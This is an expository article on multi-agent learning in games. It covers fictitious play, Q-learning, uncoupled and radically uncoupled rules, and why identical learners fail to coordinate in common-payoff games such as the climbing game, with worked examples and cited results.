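# Learning in games when all players use the same algorithm, and when players do not know of each other

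## Games, learning rules and what players can share

The theory of learning in games is about decision makers who face one another repeatedly and adjust their behaviour to what they have seen. It dates from the early 1950s, when George Brown proposed fictitious play, a procedure in which each player best-responds to the average of its opponent's past actions. Computer scientists took up the subject when they began to train several programs in one environment. Researchers in both fields study whether such players end up at an equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Many theorems show that they do in particular classes of games, and most of these theorems assume that every player follows the same procedure.

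Two online shops sell the same kettle, and each sets its price with a program that tries different prices, records the profit and favours the prices that earned more. The shops may rent the same program from one vendor, with the same default settings and nightly update, or one shop may have written its own. Or neither program may model a competitor, so that each treats its rival's price cuts as changes in demand. A theorem about the first situation may not cover the other two, even though the game is the same in all three. It is an open question how much a convergence result depends on the game and how much on what the players have in common. Shah and Marden (2026) found in *On the Fragility of Efficiency* that nearly all existing results on players who see only their own actions and payoffs require every player to use the same algorithm.

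### Games and equilibria

In a game, each player chooses from a set of actions and receives a payoff that depends on everyone's actions. In a repeated game, the players play the same game round after round. Shah and Marden use a prisoner's dilemma that can be read as a price war between two shops. If both charge the high price, each earns 0.5. If one undercuts the other, it earns 0.8 and the other earns nothing. If both charge the low price, each earns 0.2.

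A policy is a player's plan of action, giving the probability of each action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Write Uᵢ for player i's expected payoff and π₋ᵢ for the policies of the others; then the condition is

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative π′ᵢ.

Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomise. In the price war, the only equilibrium is for both shops to charge the low price, because a shop earns more by doing so whether the other charges the high price (0.8 instead of 0.5) or the low one (0.2 instead of 0). Policies that react to past prices can sustain the high price as an equilibrium of the whole repeated game, because undercutting then brings retaliation. Most convergence theorems for repeated games concern the equilibrium of the single round.

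A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over the players' joint actions from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The players' actions may be correlated. For example, suppose two drivers meet at a crossing, where getting through earns 1, waiting earns 0 and a crash gives each driver −10. A traffic light that lets each through half the time gives each an average of 0.5. A driver who always went while the other obeyed the light would average −4.5, and one who always waited would get 0. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the traffic light is not a Nash equilibrium because the drivers act on a common signal. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned with the best fixed action in hindsight. If no player has positive regret after many rounds, the distribution of their joint play over those rounds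 is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, adds a state that the players' actions can change. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) defines it by a finite set of states s, a set of actions for each player, payoffs rᵢ(s, a) that depend on the state and the joint action a, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that reduces the weight of later payoffs. Player i wants to maximise the expected value of Σₖ γᵏ rᵢ(sₖ, aₖ). For the shops, the state could be the stock in each warehouse, since a low price today leaves less to sell tomorrow. A policy now gives action probabilities for each state, and an equilibrium in such policies always exists. The model reduces to a repeated game if there is only one state, and to a Markov decision process if there is only one player. The Markov decision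 process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a single agent learns from rewards.

Three classes of game are easier to learn in than games in general. One is the potential game, in which a single function φ changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. The price war is a potential game, with φ equal to 0 when both shops charge the high price, 0.3 when one undercuts the other, and 0.5 when both charge the low price. Here φ is highest where the shops' joint profit is lowest, so convergence in a potential game does not guarantee a good outcome.

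A Markov potential game is a stochastic game with a potential function Φ over whole policies. If Vᵢ(π) is player i's expected total payoff, Φ must satisfy Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(π) − Φ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ). The simplest example is a team of robots that all receive the same reward, where Φ is their shared expected total payoff. Having a potential for the one-shot game in each state is generally not enough, because an action also affects the next state and therefore everyone's later payoffs. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, do derive the Markov potential property from a stage-by-stage one, but for games in which each player's actions affect only its own part of the state.

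With deterministic policies, a game is weakly acyclic if, from every joint policy, some sequence of single-player best responses leads to an equilibrium, though other sequences may cycle forever. Matching pennies, in which one player wins 1 from the other if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ, is not weakly acyclic, because the loser can always gain by turning its coin. It becomes weakly acyclic if both players can also leave, where a player who leaves alone gets 1, the one left behind gets 0, and each gets 2 if both leave. The loser can then do equally well by turning its coin or leaving, and if it leaves, the other player's best response is to leave too, which gives an equilibrium. Every finite potential game is also weakly acyclic, since each improving move raises the potential, which can take only finitely many values.

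### Two updates, and what a second learner does to them

A learning rule turns what a player has observed so far into its next action or policy. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan set out in 1992, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the long-run value of each action in each state. After playing a in state s, the learner sees a payoff r and the next state s′, and sets

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ].

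The bracket measures surprise, which is the payoff just received plus the discounted value of the best action b in the next state, minus the value the table predicted. The learner adjusts its prediction by a fraction α of this difference. This fraction is the step size, or learning rate, and it sets how much weight a rule gives to new information. Only the entry for the action just played changes, so this is a case of chosen-action updating. Learners usually play the action that looks best, but occasionally play a random one so that every entry keeps being updated.

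This works for a lone learner. Ozdaglar and colleagues give the standard theorem, which John Tsitsiklis proved in 1994. In a Markov decision process, the table converges to the true values with probability one if the learner updates every entry infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at the right pace (their sum is infinite, but the sum of their squares is finite). The proof relies on random noise in payoffs and transitions averaging out, and on the update moving the table, on average, towards a fixed target, with the largest error in the table shrinking by a factor of γ at each stage of the argument.

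When a second player is also learning, the values the first player is trying to estimate keep changing. If shop 2 charges the high price with probability q, the high price is worth 0.5q to shop 1 and the low price is worth 0.2 + 0.6q, which is better at every q. But if shop 1 tested the high price mostly while q was 0.9, and the low price mostly after q had fallen to 0.1, its table would hold about 0.45 for the high price and 0.26 for the low one, which ranks them the wrong way round. More data of the same kind will not correct the ranking while q keeps changing, and q changes partly in response to shop 1's own prices.

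Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, called multiagent environments inherently non-stationary for this reason. In independent learning, each player updates from its own observations, without communication or a central coordinator. According to Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, an independent learner faces a Markov decision process exactly when the other agents are stationary, so it stops facing one when they learn. Independent learners may still converge, but the single-agent proof does not cover them, and any guarantee needs an argument about all the players at once.

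The other common update is the policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly. The policy depends on parameters θᵢ, and the player moves them uphill on its own payoff with step size η:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + η ∇Vᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), with the gradient taken over θᵢ alone.

Players rarely know this gradient, so they estimate it from play. After an episode with total discounted payoff R, a player can use the estimate R · Σₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ), which shifts probability towards the actions that occur in episodes with higher payoffs.

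A lone learner taking small steps improves a fixed objective, but when two players learn at once, each one's steps change the other's objective. In matching pennies, let x and y be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of heads exceed one half. The first player's expected payoff is 4xy and the second's is −4xy, so a simultaneous gradient step of size η takes (x, y) to (x + 4ηy, y − 4ηx), and x² + y² grows by the factor 1 + 16η². Each player follows the correct gradient, but together they move away from the equilibrium at (0, 0), even though they use the same rule and step size and update at the same time.

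### What a rule may use

Convergence also depends on how much information a rule uses. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) introduced the distinction that most later work follows. A rule is uncoupled if it does not depend on the other players' payoff functions, though it may use their observed behaviour and the player's own payoff function. A rule without that restriction is coupled. Coupled rules make the problem too easy because, in a game with a single equilibrium, players can move straight to it once they have computed it, which requires everyone's payoff functions.

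Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth uncoupled dynamic reaches Nash equilibrium in every game, even if every game considered has only one. Some uncoupled rules do reach correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell summarized this contrast as a "Coordination Conservation Law", not meant too strictly, that some coordination must be in either the equilibrium concept or the dynamic. They also noted that restricting attention to one family of games can reveal information to the players. For example, a player who knows that a two-player game is zero-sum, so that one player's gain is the other's loss, can work out its opponent's payoffs from its own.

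Definitions vary slightly between papers. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) also requires that an uncoupled rule not depend on the other players' learning rules. Players may still all use the same rule, but it cannot depend on their knowing this. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) distinguishes feedback that reveals an opponent's whole policy after each round from feedback that reveals only the action the opponent drew from it.

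A radically uncoupled rule uses only the player's own actions and payoffs, and the state if there is one. Foster and Young introduced the term in *Regret testing* (2006), and their rule works without the player knowing that an opponent exists. Shah and Marden call such rules "completely uncoupled" and others call them "payoff-based"; *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) treats the three names as equivalent. Q-learning over a player's own actions is radically uncoupled. Fictitious play is uncoupled but not radically so, because it counts the opponent's actions.

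*Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) defines its payoff-based rules without specifying where the payoffs come from. They may come from other players or from something else, and any other players may learn by a different rule. A theorem about where play ends up needs assumptions about these things, including what the players share.

### What players can have in common

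A shared ingredient is anything the players have in common besides the game itself. The two shops could share any of the following.

| Ingredient | How the shops could share it | What it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | Both rent the same program | Reactions that a proof can count on |
| Step sizes and other settings | Both keep the vendor's defaults | Known relative speeds of learning |
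| Clock | Both update at midnight | Stretches in which nobody changes policy |
| Starting values | Both begin from the list price | The same first target |
| Action labels | "Option 1" is the same price for both | A common way to break ties |
| Random numbers | Both draw on one public seed | Correlated actions without messages |
| Roles | One shop leads and the other follows | A way out of symmetry |
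| Number of players | Both know that there are two sellers | Settings scaled to the group |

Learning is homogeneous when players use the same rule with the same parameters, and heterogeneous when they differ in rule, parameters or information. Players who update at different times are asynchronous.

Shah and Marden show that even a difference in players' settings can do harm. They took a well-studied radically uncoupled rule designed to bring players to the joint action with the highest total payoff. Each player remembers a baseline action, the payoff it brought, and a mood. A content player usually repeats its baseline action, and experiments only with the tiny probability ε^c. If its payoff changes, it usually becomes discontent. A discontent player picks actions at random, and after a payoff u it becomes content with probability ε^(b(1−u)), so a high payoff is much more likely to make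 it content than a low one. The setting b, which is at most 1, controls how strongly this probability depends on the payoff.

For small ε, the state with the smallest sum of b(1−u) over the players prevails in the long run, because a group in which every player is discontent can settle into it most easily. If both shops have b = 1/2, the sum is 0.5 when both charge the high price and 0.6 when one undercuts the other, so they settle on the high price. If shop 1 alone changes to b = 1, with both shops still running the same rule, the sum is 0.75 when both charge the high price and 0.7 when shop 1 undercuts shop 2. Play then moves to the second outcome, in which shop 1 earns 0.8 and shop 2 earns nothing.

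Shah and Marden also prove that the weakness is general. If a radically uncoupled rule always leads its users to the highest total payoff, then in some game some player gains by switching to another radically uncoupled rule. In their proof, the deviant runs the common rule but feeds it distorted payoffs. The other players cannot see those payoffs, so play proceeds exactly as if everyone were following the common rule in a different game. The deviant can choose the distortion so that the outcome of that other game gives it a higher true payoff. The theorem covers only rules that maximise total payoff, so it does not show that rules aimed at Nash equilibrium are equally vulnerable.

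The guarantee for the same rule requires the exponent c to be at least the number of players. A shop could run the rule using only its own profits, but whoever chose c had to know roughly how many shops there were.

Removing one assumption can also require adding another. *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (2026) studies players who choose among the same options and reduce one another's payoffs when they pick the same one. Its method does not need shared random numbers, but it makes one player the coordinator, with information the others lack, and the rest followers.

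Players can all run the same learning rule without knowing that the others run it. Germano and Lugosi built a procedure that reaches Nash equilibrium if every player follows it, but in one variant the players need not know that the others follow it, or even that anyone else affects their payoffs. Other algorithms use the fact that players share a rule. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021) describes one called CMLeS, whose copies identify themselves through a sequence of actions that a player using another algorithm would not always match. If the test fails, the player drops the plan meant for copies and learns a reply to the other player.

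Players that use the same learning rule can still behave differently. Two Q-learners that explore at random, each with its own random numbers, soon have different Q-tables. Players with different rules can also behave identically, as when two unrelated programs have both settled on the low price. Identical behaviour can prevent players from coordinating. At the crossing without a traffic light, two deterministic copies that start in the same state and observe the same things will always make the same choice, so they will never reach the outcome in which one goes and the other waits.

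### Rational and convergent rules

*Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Bowling and Veloso, 2001) proposed two criteria for learning rules that the field still uses. A rule is rational if it converges to a best response whenever the other players' policies become stationary. It is convergent if play reaches an equilibrium when all players use the rule, which is called self-play. If all players use a rational rule and their policies converge, each player is best-responding to stationary opponents, so the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

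Bowling and Veloso found that existing algorithms failed to be both rational and convergent. They proposed WoLF policy hill-climbing, which follows the principle "learn quickly while losing, slowly while winning". They proved that it is rational and gave experimental evidence that it converges.

The first criterion covers opponents who have stopped learning, and the second covers opponents who use the same learning rule. Neither covers a shop whose rival runs a different program and is still learning, so a rule could meet both criteria and still give that shop no guarantee. A better proof could not remove the assumption that all players use the same rule, because it is part of the definition of "convergent".

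In *AWESOME*, Conitzer and Sandholm treat two properties as a bare minimum for a learning rule: it should learn to play optimally against stationary opponents, and it should converge to a Nash equilibrium when all players use it. They prove that their rule, which observes the other players' actions, has both properties in every finite repeated game. Q-learning has only the first, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The survey adds that no single algorithm achieves both in general games, but given the AWESOME result, this can hold at most for a wider class of games or for rules that observe less. As DiGiovanni and Zell describe it, all copies of AWESOME start from the same precomputed equilibrium.

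Later writers have set stricter criteria. DiGiovanni and Zell count learning equilibrium, in which no user of an algorithm gains by switching to a different one, among the strongest. This criterion covers play between different algorithms, not only between copies of the same one. Shah and Marden's theorem shows that radically uncoupled rules that maximise total payoff cannot meet it.

### The charge of implicit coordination

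In their 2022 review, Ozdaglar and colleagues argued that most multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithms are ways of computing an equilibrium from samples, and that coordination among the players is "either explicitly or implicitly assumed", even in zero-sum games, where the players are opponents. Some policy-gradient methods make one player wait while the other updates many times. Other methods give the two players different step sizes, so someone has to decide who learns faster. Still others have all players explore in common phases without changing policy. Self-interested players would have no obvious reason to follow such arrangements.

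The charge is fair, but part of it also applies to the review's own remedy, a set of rules for zero-sum stochastic games. These rules use two-timescale learning, in which one quantity changes so slowly that it can be treated as constant while another adjusts. In the version that gives players the least information, a player may not know that it has an opponent. The rules don't require players to exchange messages, wait or take unequal roles, but the convergence theorem still assumes that both players follow the same rules, with step sizes that meet the same conditions.

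Jordan and Kamgarpour make the same assumption explicitly. Their players do not communicate and see only their own actions, observations and rewards, but under the protocol "all players agree in advance to follow the same algorithm". The step size in their theorem also shrinks in proportion to the number of players, and a player unaware of the others would have no way to know that number.

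## Identical learners in games with a common payoff

Two robots must each choose a door to leave a warehouse. Both get a payoff of 1 if they choose different doors, and 0 if they choose the same door and block each other. This is a game with a common payoff because every joint action gives all players the same payoff. In such a game, a joint action with the highest payoff is always a Nash equilibrium, and a single controller of both robots would only have to find the largest number in a table. The robots have no conflict of interest, so if they miss the highest payoff, the cause is how they learn.

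### Fictitious play at the doors

In fictitious play, each player keeps a weight w(b) for every action b of its opponent and adds 1 to the weight of the action the opponent has just played. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, let the players begin with any initial weights. The player believes that its opponent will play b with probability

μ(b) = w(b) / Σ_b′ w(b′),

and chooses the action a with the highest expected payoff Σ_b μ(b) u(a, b), where u(a, b) is its payoff for playing a against b.

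Suppose both robots start with weight 1 on door A and 1.41 on door B. Each expects the other to go to B, so both go to A and collide.

| Round | Each robot's weights on A and B | Each robot's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1.41 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 2 and 1.41 | B | 0 |
| 3 | 2 and 2.41 | A | 0 |
| 4 | 3 and 2.41 | B | 0 |

The weight on B minus the weight on A alternates between 0.41 and −0.59. It never reaches zero, so neither robot is ever indifferent and they keep colliding forever. The share of rounds in which each robot uses each door approaches one half. Choosing each door with probability one half is a Nash equilibrium, and robots that really randomised this way would earn 0.5 per round on average. Under the usual definition, given by Ozdaglar and colleagues, fictitious play converges if the players' beliefs approach a Nash equilibrium, so these robots have converged even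 though they never earn anything.

Sela and Herreiner (1997), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, credit Fudenberg and Kreps with an example of this kind. In their version the players earn 1 for matching, and swapping the names of one player's actions turns it into the door game. Fudenberg and Kreps argued that converging frequencies are the wrong test of whether players have learned a mixed equilibrium, because players' beliefs can settle while their actions do not, and because the actions of players who choose independently can end up correlated. In the door game the correlation is perfect, but players using fictitious play cannot detect it, because each counts the other's actions without noting its own action in the same round.

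If the robots instead earn 1 for using the same door, identical beliefs help them. Each expects the other to choose B, so both choose it. The weight on B then rises to 2.41, and both robots keep choosing B from then on.

### Why copies never take different actions

Any deterministic rule can fail in the same way as fictitious play. In a symmetric game, a player who plays a against b gets u(a, b) whichever player it is. Suppose both players start in the same state and use the same deterministic rule, which chooses a player's next action from the record of its own actions, the other's actions and its payoffs. In round 1 both records are empty, so both players choose the same action. If they have chosen the same action in every round so far, their records are identical, and the rule gives them the same action again. By induction, they never take different actions. The proof holds even if the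 rule plans far ahead or models the opponent in detail.

Each condition in the proof is something the robots share, and removing one can let them stop colliding. Suppose the outcome in which robot 1 takes A and robot 2 takes B still pays 1, but the reverse pays 1.1. Robot 1 now has more to gain from door B and robot 2 from door A, so the game is no longer the same for both. With the same starting weights, the robots collide eight times. In round 9 their weights are 5 and 5.41. Robot 1 compares 5.41 for A with 1.1 × 5 = 5.5 for B and chooses B, while robot 2 compares 5.95 for A with 5 for B and chooses A. They keep these doors from then on. Sela and Herreiner proved that two fictitious players coordinate with probability one in almost every two-by-two coordination game. When the payoff is common, their condition for an exception is that both good outcomes pay exactly the same.

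A difference in timing also works. If only robot 2 revises its choice after the first collision, it moves to B while robot 1 stays at A, and neither then has a reason to change.

Two robots may fail to coordinate even if their learning rules differ. Suppose robot 1 uses fictitious play as before, while robot 2 starts at A and afterwards replies only to robot 1's last action. Robot 2 then also plays A, B, A, B, and the two collide in every round. This contradicts a theorem in Sela and Herreiner's paper that a player with unlimited memory eventually coordinates with one whose memory is limited, whatever their initial beliefs. The proof counts only the rounds played and does not account for fractional starting weights. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which fit the paper's model exactly, produce the same endless sequence.

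### Private coins and precedent

Two copies of one rule can avoid colliding forever if the rule uses random numbers and each copy draws its own. Suppose each robot tosses a fair coin to choose a door until it earns 1, and then repeats its last choice forever. The robots choose different doors with probability 1/2 in each round of tossing, so the first success comes after Σₜ t(1/2)ᵗ = 2 rounds on average. If each coin instead shows A with probability p, the chance of success in each round is 2p(1 − p), which is highest for a fair coin. The rule is radically uncoupled because a robot needs only its own choice and payoff. However, it works only if the partner also stops tossing after a success. If both robots draw from one public seed, the induction applies again and they collide forever.

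Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller made this idea precise in 1990 for players who have no common names for their actions. Such players cannot aim for "the left one" together, so they have to randomise equally among the actions they cannot tell apart. Once they coordinate by chance, they have a precedent, because they can now identify actions by what they did last time. A failed attempt can also create a precedent. If two players who want to match have three actions and pick two different ones, the third is the only action that neither has tried, and both can choose it next if they observe each other's choices and reason in the same way. The lever game, a test for separately trained agents, poses a similar problem.

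### Where fictitious play converges

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in every two-player zero-sum game. Monderer and Shapley (1996), in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests*, proved the same for games in which any number of players share a common payoff, and for games with the same best responses as such a game. This theorem covers the door game, so convergence does not guarantee that the players ever earn anything. Both results concern beliefs and assume that all players use fictitious play. But a player using fictitious play learns a best response to any opponent whose play becomes stationary, whatever rule that opponent follows.

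In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a game in which even the players' beliefs fail to converge. Each player picks one of three numbers. One player gets a payoff of 1 for matching the other, and the other gets a payoff of 1 for being one number ahead, with 1 counting as one ahead of 3. The players cycle through the numbers in runs. Each run is longer than the last by a roughly constant factor, so the newest run always shifts the frequencies of past choices.

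Convergence can also be very slow. Panageas, Patris and colleagues showed in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* that the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially with the number of actions. For zero-sum games with n actions, Daskalakis and Pan found in *A Counter-Example to Karlin’s Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* that if players break ties unfavourably, the error after t rounds can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n). With ten actions, reducing it to a tenth could take on the order of ten billion rounds. Extending fictitious play to stochastic games is also difficult because the value of each state changes as the players learn.

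### The climbing game

Fictitious players see what their opponent does. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied players who may not even know that they have a partner. These independent learners run ordinary Q-learning on their own actions. In a repeated game this means moving Q(a) a fraction α of the way towards each payoff that action a brings. One of the games is now a standard test, called the climbing game:

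| | Player 2: a | Player 2: b | Player 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Player 1: b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Player 1: c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is (a, a), but early in learning both players explore almost at random. If player 2 picks each action a third of the time, player 1's average payoffs are −6.33 for a, −5.67 for b and 1.67 for c. Player 1 therefore drifts towards c, and so does player 2, whose average for c is 3.67. If player 2 instead plays a with probability p and divides the rest equally between b and c, player 1's average payoff is 26p − 15 for a and 2.5(1 − p) for c, so a is better than c only if p exceeds 0.61.

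In Claus and Boutilier's run, the players first settled near (c, c), which yields 5. As exploration declined, one of them found that b yields 6 against c, and the other then found that b yields 7 against b. They stayed at (b, b), because a player who tries a there loses 30. This sequence of improvements gives the game its name, though it ends below the highest payoff. Observing the partner's actions helped little, because learners who kept a value for every joint action still judged their own actions by averaging those values over the partner's past play. These averages are roughly what the independent learners' tables contain.

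Claus and Boutilier also stated a theorem, with an informal argument, that both kinds of learner reach some equilibrium with probability one, though not necessarily a good one. The players must try every action infinitely often while their exploration tends to zero, and their step sizes must shrink as in the single-agent theorem. Each player must also explore at random so that the players cannot "become strictly correlated", a condition that rules out the failure at the doors.

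Researchers call the tendency to choose safe but mediocre actions relative overgeneralisation. Garrido-Merchán gives a newer example in which two Q-learners earn 4 on a problem where a central controller immediately earns 10. He notes that the best-known remedies all replace the average over the partner's behaviour with something closer to a maximum.

### Optimistic Q-learning

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, took this remedy to its limit. Each player treats a bad payoff as its partner's mistake and ignores it:

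Q(s, a) ← max { Q(s, a), r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) }.

Every estimate starts low and can only rise. In the climbing game, player 1's estimates end at 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c, and player 2's end at 11, 7 and 6, so both choose a. When payoffs and transitions are deterministic, each estimate rises to the value of that action when the partners respond to it as well as possible. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the players therefore learn the values a central controller would learn.

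Recording the maximum payoff for each door is not enough to get two robots through different doors, because each robot's table ends with 1 for both doors. Lauer and Riedmiller therefore added a rule that a player changes its policy only when another action's estimate becomes strictly higher than that of its current choice. The first time the robots choose different doors, each robot's estimate for its own door rises from 0 to 1, and it adopts that door. The common payoff gives both robots this signal in the same round. Later successes with the doors swapped only produce ties, so neither robot changes its policy. The robots still need private randomness, because copies that explored identically would never choose different doors.

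Players following this rule need comparable histories, though they need not see one another's actions. Suppose (a, a) and (c, c) give both players 10, while (a, c) and (c, a) give them 0. Player 2 has already learned to play c with another partner, and player 1 is new and starts with a. If player 2 happens to explore a before player 1 explores c, player 1 sees 10 and settles on a. Player 2 now has 10 recorded for both actions, and because this is only a tie, it stays with c. When player 1 later explores c, it also records a tie and stays with a. Neither player ever has a reason to change, so apart from occasional exploration they receive 0 forever.

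### Two players acting as one controller

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2003), in *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently*, turned the induction about identical copies into a method. They start from R-MAX, a single-agent algorithm they published in 2002. R-MAX builds a model of its environment, assigns the highest possible reward to anything it has not tried enough, and always follows the best plan under that model. The high rewards assigned to untested actions lead it to explore without random numbers.

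In a team, every player runs R-MAX as if it were a single controller choosing joint actions, then carries out its own part. All players begin with the same model, see the same state and receive the same payoff, so their models stay identical and each player can infer what the others did without seeing it. At the doors, the imagined controller might try (A, A) first and receive 0, then try (A, B), receive 1 and keep choosing it. The robots take different doors in round 2 because each knows whether it is robot 1 or robot 2. The induction does not apply here because it requires identical inputs, and these roles make the robots' inputs different.

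If the players have no agreed order, each draws one at random. With two players, the draws agree half the time. When both players believe they are player 1, they make identical choices and earn nothing, so they know the trial failed. They repeat the draw many times, and each keeps the order that earned the most. The chance that ten draws all disagree is less than one in a thousand. With three players, each trial succeeds with probability 1/36, because all three must draw the same order out of six.

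Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that the team gets close to the best possible average payoff in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, the accuracy required and the time a good policy takes to approach its long-run average payoff. The players must know that they have a common interest, how many of them there are, the highest possible reward and a bound on the number of actions available to each of the others. They must also use the same algorithm with the same accuracy settings, which Brafman and Tennenholtz consider natural for the parts of one distributed system, or where a commonly accepted standard exists.

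For repeated games with fixed payoffs, they propose a much simpler method. All players act at random for a while, then each keeps repeating the action it played when it first received its highest payoff. With k actions each, two players play a given best pair with probability 1/k² per round, so k³ random rounds are almost always enough. In the climbing game, 27 random rounds include (a, a) with probability about 96%.

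### When payoffs are noisy

Optimism depends on payoffs being deterministic. In their 2012 survey *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat tested it on a climbing game in which (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a steady 7. An optimistic player cannot tell whether a high payoff came from luck or from good teamwork, so it soon records 14 for b, which beats the 11 it records for a. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) states that Lauer and Riedmiller's guarantee applies only to deterministic teams, and gives what it describes as the first guarantees of the best team outcome for independent learners in stochastic teams.

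R-MAX can handle random transitions because it counts how often each one occurs, but it stores only the first payoff it receives for each joint action. An unusually high first payoff would therefore stay in the model. If each player received its own noisy version of the common payoff, the players' models could also diverge, and the players would then carry out parts of different plans.

Matignon and colleagues also tested two compromises between the average and the maximum. Hysteretic Q-learning, which they had introduced in 2007, uses a step size α when a payoff exceeds the estimate and a smaller one, β, when it falls short. Recursive FMQ stores both the average and the highest payoff of each action, and weights the highest by how often it occurs. If the partner always plays b in the noisy game, b scores 10.5, halfway between its average payoff of 7 and its highest of 14. This is just below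 the 11 that a scores when the partner always plays a. The percentages below are the shares of 500 trials that ended at the best outcome, after the researchers tuned each method's exploration.

| Learning rule | Fixed payoffs | (b, b) pays 14 or 0 | All payoffs noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| WoLF policy hill-climbing | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Optimistic Q-learning | 100% | 7% | not tested |
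| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

The right amount of optimism depends on the game. Suppose player 2 picks its actions uniformly at random in the partly noisy version, and player 1 uses hysteretic Q-learning with small steps. Player 1's estimates settle where the expected rises and falls cancel. If β is a tenth of α, they settle at 6.7 for a, 6.1 for b and 4.2 for c, which correctly ranks a first. If β is a twentieth of α, the payoffs of 14 put b ahead, at 9.3 against 8.6 for a. If β is a quarter of α, the payoffs of −30 have too much weight, and c ranks first.

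The survey sorts the causes of failure into five types. A game may have several best outcomes, and players fail if they aim for different ones, as with the two doors. Partners change as they learn. Payoffs or transitions may be random. A best outcome may be "shadowed", meaning that a lone deviation from it lowers the payoff more than any lone deviation from a worse outcome, as at (a, a). Finally, partners' exploration adds noise, which grows with the number of players. If each player explores 10% of the time, at least one explores in 19% of rounds with two players and in 41% with five. In a noisy team game that Matignon and colleagues designed, plain Q-learning reached the best outcome in 98% of trials with three players and in 6% with four.

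Exploration schedules mattered as much as the learning rule. In one penalty game, the common payoff is 10 for (a, a) and (c, c), 2 for (b, b), and −100 when one player chooses a and the other c. Q-learners chose almost at random at first, then increasingly favored the actions they estimated to be best as a "temperature" parameter fell. The temperature was multiplied by a constant factor each round. The learners found a best outcome in none of the trials with a factor of 0.9, in 97% with 0.997 and in 73% with 0.998. Independent players meeting for the first time could not find the right schedule by trial and error, as an engineer could.

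These experiments used tables and small games. In an early use of neural networks, *Karlsruhe Brainstormers* (2001), Riedmiller, Merke and colleagues trained two simulated footballers against two defenders. The pair's scoring rate was 55%, compared with 10% for a simple policy of getting the ball and trying to score. The researchers used an adjusted form of single-agent Q-learning because the theory of optimistic learning covered only deterministic settings. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still lists relative overgeneralisation as a critical problem for decentralised learners. It describes a newer approach in which each learner models the transitions that would follow if its partners acted optimally, which applies the optimistic assumption to states as well as payoffs.

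Too much optimism also hurts learners that use neural networks. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) tested hysteretic Q-learning in Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen, and found that performance fell when the step size for worse-than-expected results became too small. The paper's own method applies optimism to the policy update instead, so inflated values do not accumulate in a table or network, but the paper acknowledges that it can still go wrong when rewards are random. In a task where players balance a ball together, *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an average score of 169.2 for its best optimistic learners, 167.9 for hysteretic ones and 167.1 for plain independent Q-learners. These averages differ little, and the clearer benefit is reliability, since the standard deviation was 1.6 for the best optimistic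 learners and 4.1 for the plain ones.

### Partners who use another rule

An optimistic Q-learner can lead a more cautious partner to the best outcome, provided that the partner is still learning and exploring. In the climbing game with fixed payoffs, an optimistic learner that has once received a payoff of 11 keeps playing a. An ordinary Q-learner paired with it then earns about 11 with a, −30 with b and 0 with c, so it learns to play a as well.

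A partner that has stopped learning is more dangerous. Suppose player 2 is a fixed program that plays b 99% of the time and a 1% of the time. The optimist eventually receives 11 for playing a and plays a from then on, averaging −29.6, when playing b would average 6.6. Optimistic Q-learning therefore fails Bowling and Veloso's criterion of rationality, which requires a best response to stationary partners. Plain Q-learning and fictitious play meet it. Optimistic Q-learning ignores low payoffs because they may come from its partner's exploration, so it can't learn that this partner will never settle on a.

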